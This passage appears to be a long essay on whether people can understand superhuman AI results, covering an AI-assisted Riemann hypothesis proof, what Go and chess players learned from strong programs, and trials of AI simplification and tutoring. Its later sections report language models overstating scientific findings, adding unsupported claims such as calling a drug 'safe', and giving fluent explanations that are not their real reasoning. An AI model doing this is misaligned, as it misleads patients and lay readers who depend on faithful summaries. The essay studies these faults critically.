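In *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, Dunn (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 make a website for people with no training in the subject. In the first chapter, the terms of the zeta function are blocks laid end to end, and readers can change s and watch the blocks shrink. In the second, they switch on one prime after another and see which whole numbers can be built from them. When s becomes a complex number, the blocks turn into arrows joined tip to tail, and the chain curls in towards a single point, which is the value of the function. All this is faithful to the mathematics, and an adult who remembers some school algebra could enjoy it.

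Six of the site's eight chapters build up to the statement of the hypothesis and its connection with the primes, and only one is about the proof. That chapter has room only for an outline of the argument, which takes more than a thousand pages to write out.

Naskręcki has also made an illustrated atlas of the proof itself, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). It divides the argument into 14 components, links them to the code, and offers "the proof in three sentences". But to understand the first of its three parts, a reader needs to know about primitive characters, theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa-type bounds, so the atlas is a useful guide for number theorists but tells a lay listener very little.

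### Half a page for a weaker result

An earlier AI proof suggests how much an expert can shorten an argument once he understands it. In October OpenAI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis says that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 1/2. The weaker form only requires that there are none above some fixed number less than 1, and OpenAI's two papers use 7/8 and 11/12.

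Superinteressante reports that one of these papers was 49 pages long and that Maksym Radziwiłł, of New York University, said a few weeks later that he had condensed its argument to half a page. Radziwiłł had called the papers horribly written. A hundredfold reduction is good evidence that a long AI proof can contain a short idea, which fits the view that understanding is compression. But half a page written by one number theorist for other number theorists can rely on everything they already know, and a lay listener would need a book's worth of preparation before reading it.

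Other ways of shortening a proof have drawbacks, such as proving less or leaving some of the work in other people's papers. Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, set out to give a shorter and more readable proof of the same result, but reached a boundary of only 599/600, which is much weaker than 7/8. The proof is shorter partly because it cites another mathematician's published theorem instead of giving a separate derivation, and partly because it treats one function instead of a whole family.

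Mathematicians who try to read AI-written papers often complain about them. Youness Lamzouri, of the University of Lorraine, spent two hours in August on a paper by Claude about a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. He could tell that it had some merit but found it too complicated and gave up. Bryce Kerr, of the University of New South Wales, starts by asking an AI to explain the new ideas and the general picture, then tries to fill in the details himself. The same kind of system that writes badly when it has no particular reader in mind may explain ideas quite well to someone who asks it questions, though Kerr is an expert who knows what to ask.

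### The argument over proof and understanding

In September 2026, before the proof appeared, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They thought AI companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

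Several mathematicians made similar complaints about Alpöge's proof. Brian Conrad, of Stanford University, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. The Algorithmic Bridge collected other reactions. Andrew Granville, of the Université de Montréal, called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account before announcing anything. Radziwiłł said that mathematicians, like other scientists, ask why, and that "this doesn't answer it at all".

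James Maynard, another Fields medallist, was 98 or 99 percent certain that the proof was correct, and thought it might rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understood it. He was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). Hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis, but "we really wanted to know why it was true," he told the New York Times.

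Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is useful whether or not anyone can read the proof. Mathematicians had proved large parts of number theory on the condition that a more general version of the hypothesis holds. Alpöge and Claude proved that version for the functions involved in many of those results, so these results are now theorems. But mathematicians had also hoped that a proof would give them new ideas for other problems, and they need to understand the proof to get those ideas.

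Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge. He tells his students that understanding is the goal, and he wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". He borrowed Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book, and described Alpöge as a reader who had found the right volume and didn't claim to be its author in the usual way. Calegari wrote that work on the Riemann hypothesis could now begin.

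Conrad's objection is mostly about how a mathematician should behave, and you can agree with it and still think the release helped people understand the proof. If Alpöge had kept the code until he could explain it himself, Rubinstein, Holtz and the Zagreb group would have had nothing to work on. Together they probably explained more of it in two weeks than he could have alone.

In a talk at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao divided mathematical work into five stages: producing a proof, checking it, explaining it, getting the community to digest it, and building it into theory and teaching. He said that AI and Lean speed up the first two stages but can't manage the other three by themselves. In the weeks after the announcement, AI also did much of the explaining, but mathematicians steered it.

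Explaining the proof may also help win the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize for a solution, which requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hasn't decided whether to award Alpöge the prize.

### Badly explained, or too long for a lifetime

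Before this proof existed, Litt distinguished proofs that are badly explained from those too complicated to understand in a lifetime. The Riemann proof now looks much more like the badly explained kind. Sernau's team removed more than 99 percent of the code within five days, and Slijepčević allows several years for reading the proof, well short of a lifetime. Alpöge expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary and has written that the hypothesis "should be easy".

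The proof's ideas don't seem to be beyond human minds either. In March 2026, Tao said that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that it needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. If so, readers are struggling with the quantity of mathematics, most of which people invented. That would make the proof a poor test of whether people could understand concepts that only a superintelligent system could form.

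The method already works in a new case, which is one sign that it is becoming clearer. On 29 November, Axiom Math (2026) extended it to the zeta functions of other number systems, such as the numbers of the form a + b√2, where a and b are fractions, in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*. The extension relies on three results from the literature. Applying an idea to a new case is part of understanding it, but Axiom Math is a company that builds AI for mathematics, so it isn't clear how much of this understanding belongs to people.

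It is also possible that any proof of the hypothesis has to be long. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil published a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, a researcher at Stanford, who claims to prove the generalised hypothesis without AI. Masullo wrote for human readers from the start and still needed that many pages. Other mathematicians have not yet accepted the manuscript, and Datta reports that Masullo released it with gaps in the logic.

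Slijepčević believes that a much better proof exists. Mathematicians call a proof a "Proof from the Book" if it is so elegant that no shorter one exists and it shows the real reason something is true. He says they agree that the Alpöge–Claude proof isn't one. There are several elegant partial proofs of the hypothesis, each with a gap, and he hopes to find an idea in the machine's argument that fills one of the gaps. A lay listener probably couldn't read a better proof either. But if it replaced the theta tower with something simpler, an explainer could tell her more about why the ceiling exists, and she would have to take less on trust.

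## What chess and Go players have learned from superhuman programs

Mathematicians have had only a few weeks to learn from the Riemann proof, but Go players have had about ten years with programs that outplay them, and chess players more than twenty. Both groups of players have also left a good record of their progress, because professionals write down their games and a program can grade every move.

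### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players had long believed that such a move early in a game gives away too much territory along the edge, and one commentator thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to regard the move as brilliant.

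AlphaGo produced only numbers, so people had to work out a reason for the move afterwards. Roughly, AlphaGo let Lee have territory at the edge in return for influence over the centre. A lay listener can follow that explanation in a minute, but the same trade would be bad in many other positions, and she can't tell from the explanation which ones. Professionals can judge when the trade is good, and they now play moves of this kind much more readily. They have also taken up early invasions of the corner, which teachers discouraged until programs kept playing them.

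### Reasons or copied moves

Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the one a Go program would have chosen. Human moves improved after AlphaGo. Players also made more moves that had not appeared in earlier recorded games, and these new moves were good more often than new moves had been in the past.

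*Computers and chess masters* describes a related study by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of Go play had been fairly stable until a strong program became freely available in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years, with younger players gaining most. Go players in the Korean army, who couldn't use the program, did not improve significantly over the same period, so the programs probably caused the improvement.

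What the players learned is less clear. *Hybrid social learning* reports that human moves have matched a program's choices much more often since 2017, and suggests that players may be copying solutions and passing them on. A player can use a good move this way without understanding the idea behind it. The rise in new moves doesn't rule out copying, since a professional could find a move on her computer and be the first person to play it in a tournament. Shin and colleagues say only that AI may have prompted players to break with traditional strategies and explore new moves.

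Memorising helps most in the opening, where the same positions recur. By the middle of a game nearly every position is new, so changes in how people play there are better evidence that they have learned something general. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how much the fights on different parts of the board depend on one another. They added a stone at a random point and had a program estimate which groups and areas became more likely to change hands, then repeated this many times. If distant areas tend to shift together, a single move can affect the whole board.

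Professionals since 2016 have kept more of these linked fights open than earlier players did, almost as many as a strong program does. That would be hard to do from memory. But the increase began after 2008, when programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AlphaGo can't be the only cause. People also still make more mistakes as the fights accumulate.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

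The Go players chose when and how to study, so nobody knows which ideas they took from the programs. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They extracted specific ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned entirely by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

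When AlphaZero examines a position, its neural network computes thousands of numbers, and a search procedure uses the results to explore possible lines of play. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, one for each number in a layer of the network. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the products gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

To find the weights, they compared the line that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. Suppose it chose a line because its pieces would become more active. The score for piece activity should then be higher along that line than along the others. At each step, the weights therefore had to satisfy

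v · z⁺ > v · z⁻,

where v is the list of weights, z⁺ holds the network's numbers in the chosen line, and z⁻ holds the numbers at the same step of a rejected line. For plans that prevent something, the inequality runs the other way. Many lists of weights satisfy these conditions, and the researchers took the one with the smallest total weight, ignoring minus signs, because this makes most of the weights zero and keeps the concept simple.

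To find advanced ideas, the researchers looked at positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 Elo points higher, which means it would score about 61 percent against the weaker one.

This produced many candidates. To find out which were teachable, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student, one that knew chess but chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. They also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and kept only the concepts whose own examples taught the student more than the random positions did. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

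The researchers then checked whether the remaining concepts were new. They tried to rebuild each concept's list of weights from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in grandmasters' games, and kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match. This removed another 27.1 percent, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates. A concept that passed could still be familiar to some player whose games were not in the sample.

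The four grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated lines, and finally tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

All four did better the second time. Three had 12 puzzles each and went from 0 correct answers to 5, from 4 to 7, and from 3 to 5. The fourth had 16 puzzles and went from 6 to 7. Together they solved 13 puzzles before the lesson and 24 after it. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

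With so few players and puzzles, one or two lucky answers make a large difference, and the fourth player's gain is a single puzzle. The study also had no control group. A second group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions from AlphaZero's play would have helped to test other explanations for the gains, and the researchers did make that comparison with the machine student. The second set of puzzles may have been easier for some concepts, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. Or the lesson may have taught the players only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who look for hidden ideas all the time, but they can't rule it out, and they call the study a proof of concept.

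### What the grandmasters were not told

The grandmasters learned entirely from examples. Nobody named or described the concepts, and the players didn't know which puzzles belonged together. Schut and colleagues chose this method partly because written explanations can go wrong.

One puzzle shows why words might have failed. White wants a bishop on the square e3, and the grandmaster moved it there directly. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the squares around Black's king, though the detour seems to give Black a free move. In one line of play, White can later give up the queen and come out ahead, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

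It is possible to explain that move, but harder to explain the concept. In another puzzle for the same concept, White moves the queen to a modest square and eventually sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. The researchers describe the shared idea as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive aims, often by improving where the pieces stand. They admit that this may not capture the concept, and that it isn't obvious what the examples have in common. The description would fit thousands of ordinary chess moves. Yet the grandmaster who studied the concept improved from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4 on its puzzles.

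If those two answers weren't luck, the player could apply an idea to a new case even though nobody had managed to say what the idea was. That is part of understanding as defined earlier, but it depended on what the player already knew. A grandmaster sees a position as a few familiar chunks and can notice what is odd about AlphaZero's plan, while a beginner sees about thirty separate pieces.

### Putting a program's ideas into words

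Concepts that people have no words for may be common in strong programs. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but with 50 to 65 percent accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

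Language models can translate some of a chess engine's play into English. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) took 100 puzzles and had the engine Stockfish find the best answer to each of the opponent's three strongest replies at every turn. Two language models then turned these branches into written plans. When the models played the puzzles, they did better with a plan than without one, but usually not as well as with the branches, so the plans had lost some of the detail. A bare list of concepts, such as "fork" or "king safety", usually helped little. Cui and colleagues report that the plans were useful to human players too. But a player mainly learns from each plan what to do in that one puzzle.

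A reason that also applies to other positions is harder to produce. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) gave language models four positions that followed from a good move and four that followed from a worse one, and asked what feature separated them. They then tested the answers on 24 new positions in three groups. One group consisted of eight lookalikes, in which the player had made the good move but later thrown away the advantage. An answer's score was its accuracy on the group where it did worst.

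Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1 percent. In one case, the feature it gave was that White's queen stood on d1 and Black's on a5. That was true of the good examples and false of the bad ones, but it was also true of every lookalike, so it had nothing to do with why the move was good. A player might easily accept it as a reason if it appeared in a fluent paragraph.

Press and Golubev improved on this by having the models propose general ideas and test them on 200,000 positions, keeping those more common in winning positions than in losing ones. Fable 5's average rose to 29.6 percent. Fifteen titled players made 232 choices between the old and new explanations and preferred the new ones 60 percent of the time, although the margin of error includes an even split. The study didn't test whether anybody learned from the explanations. The language models were also explaining a different program's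 moves, which may be harder than explaining their own. Many of the ideas the models found, such as having more material or a dangerous passed pawn, were ones every club player already knows.

### New words and long conversations

Schut and colleagues point out that any description of a new concept will make it sound like an old one, because the available words already have meanings. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words that people and machines could share.

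Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a word for a concept to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word, using examples of the concept. Putting the word in a request then changed the model's answers, for example by making them longer or more flattering. The researchers could also ask the model what the word meant. One model said a word for incorrect answers meant "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such a description, they included it in their instructions to a model and measured whether it produced the same behaviour.

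Some descriptions passed this check because they used what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to a human reader but affect the model in the same way. People already had words for flattery and length, so these experiments don't show that a new word can teach someone a concept only a machine has. Go players call a move like AlphaGo's 37th a shoulder hit. The term is useful to people who have seen hundreds of shoulder hits, but a beginner who learns it still can't tell a good one from a bad one.

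Another proposal is to let the system teach its user through conversation. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want a model to keep track of what its user knows and misunderstands, and to offer explanations without waiting for the right question. If a user says she has never heard of gravitational waves, for instance, the model should remember this and adjust its later explanations. The user in turn should come to understand the model better. Schut and colleagues suggest a similar approach for chess, where a player would try her own move and see how AlphaZero responds.

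That would address a weakness of the grandmaster study, in which the players could see AlphaZero's lines but couldn't ask why their own moves were worse. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) raises two objections to the general proposal. Every conversation goes differently, which makes it hard to compare explanations or repeat an experiment. A model can also give fluent reasons that aren't the ones behind its answer. In chess, a player can at least test a reason against an engine, but most other subjects have no check that reliable.

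### Players who aren't masters

The measured gains were among grandmasters and professional Go players, so they are good evidence that people can learn from a superhuman system but weak evidence that a lay listener can. Schut and colleagues chose top players because they suspected that only experts could learn these concepts, and they say that other people may need a different way of teaching. Even their machine student had to know chess already, because the game is too complex to learn from a few examples of one concept.

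There is less evidence about amateurs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that both amateurs and professionals have noticeably improved with AI tutors. But Barthelemy (2025) argues in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* that an engine may rate a position as winning when the win depends on a precise series of best moves, which a weaker player is unlikely to find.

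Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tried to solve this by choosing moves that suit the player. They trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict what someone of a given rating would do next and how the game would probably end. Their system picks the move that is best given the mistakes a player of that rating tends to make, whereas Stockfish picks the move that is best if the player makes no mistakes afterwards.

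In an experiment with 20 players and 600 games, the adapted moves significantly improved the results of weak and middling players. Strong players did about as well with them as with Stockfish's moves. The system occasionally moved for the players and didn't teach them anything, so it only helped them use an idea. But an explainer could follow the same principle and give a listener the account she can best reason from, even if an expert would prefer another. This might make the explanation less faithful, just as the adapted move is sometimes not the best one.

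Even the weakest of those players knew the rules of chess. People who know much less sometimes watch professional Go on Korean television, where the broadcast shows a program's estimate of each side's chances of winning. According to *When AI Becomes Routine* (2026), a study of ten years of Korean commentary, human commentators often explain these estimates to the public and sometimes argue against them. A viewer can see on the screen that Black lost the lead after a move, but usually needs a commentator to explain why.

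## What lay readers gain from explanations written by AI

A language model could do the commentator's job in most other subjects and also answer the viewer's questions. Researchers have tested how much people learn from such explanations, mostly using medical and scientific passages and university courses.

### Simpler texts

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google trial in which 4,563 adults read short passages from medical papers, biology articles, contracts, financial guides, technology news and literature. The researchers did not give participants passages on subjects they had studied. Some participants read the original passages and others read versions by Google's model Gemini, which the researchers had tuned to use easier language while adding and losing as little as possible. Each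 passage came with two multiple-choice questions, each with five options.

People who read the simplified versions chose the right answer 48.2 percent of the time, compared with 44.3 percent for people who read the originals. The gain was largest for the medical papers, at 14.6 percentage points, followed by 5.5 points for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. Guidroz and colleagues report no clear gain for biology or for literature and philosophy. The overall gain was about the same when readers couldn't look back at the text. The participants were paid survey-takers with a reason to hurry, so people who wanted to learn might have gained more.

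Scores rose most, by 38 points, on a question about people who have both emphysema and fibrosis, two lung diseases. According to the simplified passage, their lung volume stays about the same, which is unusual, but their lungs can't exchange gases properly. A reader can pick the right answer from that without knowing why the volume stays the same. Both versions attribute this to "obstructive and restrictive" changes without explaining those terms. Emphysema over-inflates the lungs and fibrosis shrinks them, so their effects on volume roughly cancel out, while both diseases damage the tissue through which oxygen reaches the blood. With that explanation, a lay reader could work out what would happen to the volume if only the fibrosis got worse.

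An earlier study, Markowitz's *From complexity to clarity* (2024), compared lay summaries by GPT-4, now an old model, with those that the journal *PNAS* requires scientists to write for their own papers. Markowitz gave 250 people five summaries each, some by GPT-4 and some by the scientists. After reading GPT-4's summaries, people felt that they understood more, and they described the findings more accurately in their own words, although language models graded the descriptions. They also did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, but that difference could have been chance. Markowitz had chosen the 20 pairs of summaries in which GPT-4's vocabulary was simplest compared with the scientists', so a typical pair would probably show a smaller difference.

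Simple wording may be the wrong goal. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) describes a model trained to write science news that helps readers answer questions about the research. People learned more from its articles than from those of a model without that training. The other model's articles were usually on topic, but they omitted or were vague about things readers needed, such as how a mechanism worked or that an expected effect had not appeared.

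### What a tutor adds

A tutor can respond when a reader is puzzled, which a passage can't. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student was due to have one lesson at home with an AI tutor and one in class. The lessons were a week apart and covered surface tension and how fluids flow. Students spent much of the class time working on problems instead of listening to a lecture. The median test score was 2.75 before the lessons, 3.5 after the class and 4.5 after the AI tutor. The class took an hour, and the median student spent 49 minutes with the tutor.

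Kestin and colleagues didn't trust the tutor, which ran on GPT-4, to get the physics right, so they gave it complete step-by-step solutions instead of having it find the explanations itself. They credit most of the gain to feedback on demand and to students setting their own pace. They had only 142 test scores from the AI lessons, against 174 from the classes, and students who skip a lesson at home may be the weaker ones, which would inflate the gain. They wrote in the preprint's abstract that students learned "more than twice as much", but changed this to "significantly more" in the published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025).

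In *StudentBench*, researchers at Handshake AI measured the effect of an hour of tutoring (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026). The 2,383 participants, mostly students aged 18 to 23, each took the maths or verbal part of a test modelled on the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test.

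Scores were about 6 percentage points higher after an hour of AI tutoring than after the videos, or one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. The gain was small even on maths that most people had met at school. Human tutors did 0.6 points better than AI, a difference small enough for the researchers to call the two equivalent overall and for maths, though they couldn't establish this for the verbal part alone. The cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents a session, against a typical $75 for a human.

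*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) followed 7,200 students in 55 classes for a whole term, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. University teachers designed AI tools for their own courses, and a random draw decided which classes got them first. Scores in supervised exams without AI rose by about 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the 63rd percentile. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to nearly twice the estimated gain.

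Several earlier trials had found that students with a generic chatbot learned less, probably because it did their thinking for them. Most teachers in the new trial made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer. One student liked that the tool gave hints instead of answering homework questions right away. The trial was too small to show which designs worked, but making students do the work fits what Sidney Smith found when he drilled himself on strings of ones and zeros.

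### When the simple version claims more

The simplified lung passage also contains a mistake. The original describes the combination of diseases as "increasingly recognized", meaning that doctors identify it more often. Gemini's version describes it as "becoming more common", meaning that more people have it. Gemini made this mistake even after 824 rounds of tuning in which the researchers penalised the model for changing the meaning.

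Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts to see whether the summaries drew broader conclusions. They counted a conclusion as broad if it applied a result to a whole category of people instead of those in the study, described a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into advice.

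One of their examples is a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The researchers who ran the trial concluded that either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. That phrase leaves out the 26-week limit and the comparison with a placebo, so a parent who reads it may think the trial supports giving the drug for years or choosing it over another drug. It also adds the word "safe", which doesn't appear in the original conclusion.

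Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for a summary, the newer models mostly broadened more conclusions than the older ones:

| Company | Summaries with a broad conclusion, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 34, GPT-4 Turbo 50, ChatGPT-4o 65, ChatGPT-4.5 41 |
| Meta | LLaMA 2 51, LLaMA 3.3 89 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 19, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 40 |
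| DeepSeek | DeepSeek 46 |

The increases for the Claude models were not statistically significant. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made most of them worse. With that instruction, DeepSeek's figure rose to 87, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 24.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with human experts, using 100 full medical articles that specialists had summarised for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The specialists' conclusions were about as cautious as the articles', while the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. Other human writers might do worse than these specialists, since a university press office, for example, has more reason to exaggerate.

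A broad conclusion can be true. If coffee "did not" disturb people's heartbeats in a trial, it probably doesn't disturb other people's either, and a lay reader wants to know about the present. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence supported the broader claims. But a reader who has only the summary can't judge that either, because the model left out the details she would need.

All of those models are old now. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested current models for a related fault, using 40 questions from newly accepted papers that earlier research had left open. When asked to judge whether the questions had been studied, GPT-6 Astra correctly said that 98 percent had not. In ordinary answers it said this plainly only 8 percent of the time, and instead made related papers sound as if they had settled more than they had. Across 22 models, the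 more capable ones judged more accurately, but the gap between their judgements and their ordinary answers was larger.

So a model can still overstate even when it is good enough to recognise overstatement. Zyskind fixed most of the problem by having the model check each cited paper separately and building the answer from those checks, which raised Astra's clear reporting from 8 to 95 percent. Summaries for patients may need similar checks. *Faithful by Design* (2026) found that AI summaries of clinical trials usually got the statistics right but often added claims that the trial record didn't support, slightly more often when the summary was for patients.

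### The feeling of having understood

Most people think they know how a zip works. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil had people rate their understanding of 48 such things on a seven-point scale. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and rated themselves again, this time lower. A person explaining a zip soon writes that the slider pushes the teeth together, then finds that she can't say why they stay together.

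Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. They found it was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. That makes sense, because someone who tries to name a capital city either produces a name or doesn't, but someone who can picture a zip may mistake the picture for an explanation. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI could make the illusion worse, because people tend to feel they know whatever they can easily look up.

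Easy reading has a similar effect. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes an experiment in which Lisa Scharrer and colleagues had 73 people in Germany read real articles about health claims, for example that eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Some articles came from the popular press and others from publications for experts. After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claim, were more confident in their understanding, and felt less need to consult an expert than after reading the expert ones.

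Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* jokes that the small sample is a reason not to depend too heavily on these particular experts. Real articles also differ in more than difficulty, so the popular ones might have persuaded people for other reasons. But *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which Scharrer's group found the same effect when the texts differed only in whether they used technical terms or everyday words. Telling readers that a topic was complex or controversial weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

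The effect of easy wording has limits. In the 2021 study, 43 students who believed that humans cause climate change read texts that agreed or disagreed with them. Easy wording made them trust their own judgement more only when the text agreed with them. Some other researchers have found that references and details of method make a text more credible. Still, the effect also appears in video. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, showed 179 people animated summaries of studies. Plain-language versions were easier to follow, but they also seemed more credible and made viewers more confident that they could evaluate the study. A video meant to counteract this bias had no effect on viewers' judgements.

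Explanations by language models can raise confidence with little or no gain in accuracy. In the Google trial, readers of the simplified biology and literature passages became more confident but showed no clear gain in correct answers. Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people tend to overestimate how often a model's answers are right. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length didn't make it more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect how sure the model was, people became much better at judging whether its answers were right.

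A harder test of an explanation is whether it helps with a new case. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of a question. When they could read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent.

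People may even prefer an explanation that isn't based on the AI's actual reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) asked users which explanations helped them understand how an AI had reached its answer. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that a model had written independently of the reasoning behind the answer. They found the record of that reasoning helpful only 56.5 percent of the time. When the record didn't help, users trusted the answer less, and most of those answers were in fact wrong.

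### A test with an idea that is new to everyone

These problems can combine. The parent who reads that dulaglutide is effective and safe could answer every question about that summary correctly and still be wrong about what the trial found. Because the summary was easy to read, she might also see less reason to ask a doctor. A comprehension test detects this misunderstanding only if someone writes the questions from the original, as Guidroz and colleagues did. In *ReLay* (2026), a study of summaries that a chatbot tailors to each reader, medical annotators chose questions about why researchers did a study and what they found, and left out details of method. Such questions can fail to reveal that a summary has dropped a qualification.

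The best results come from the tutoring trials, in which students had to solve problems. Solving a problem, like writing out how a zip works, shows the learner what she can't yet do. That suggests an AI explainer should make a lay listener apply each part of an idea before going on to the next. This would take more of her few hours, and she would probably enjoy it less than a smooth summary.

In nearly all of these studies, the AI explained something people already understood. Gemini had a finished text to simplify, the physics tutor had worked solutions, and the internet is full of advice on GRE maths. So these studies can't show how well a superintelligent system would explain an idea of its own.

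Testing that would require a machine-discovered result that nobody had yet explained. Researchers would need a source of correct answers to new cases other than the explainer. They would also need some way of knowing the real reason for the result, to tell whether the explanation was faithful. For the Riemann proof, specialists would first have to spend years understanding the argument. Chess would be quicker because an engine can check the answers, though people would still have to work out the reasons. Researchers could repeat the AlphaZero experiment with club players, adding explanations in words and the control group it lacked, and again test the players on new positions.

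Another group of players should get equally fluent explanations that give false reasons for the same moves. If those players felt just as sure that they had understood, their confidence would not show whether an explanation was faithful. And if they did just as well in the new positions, the positions would be too easy to test understanding.
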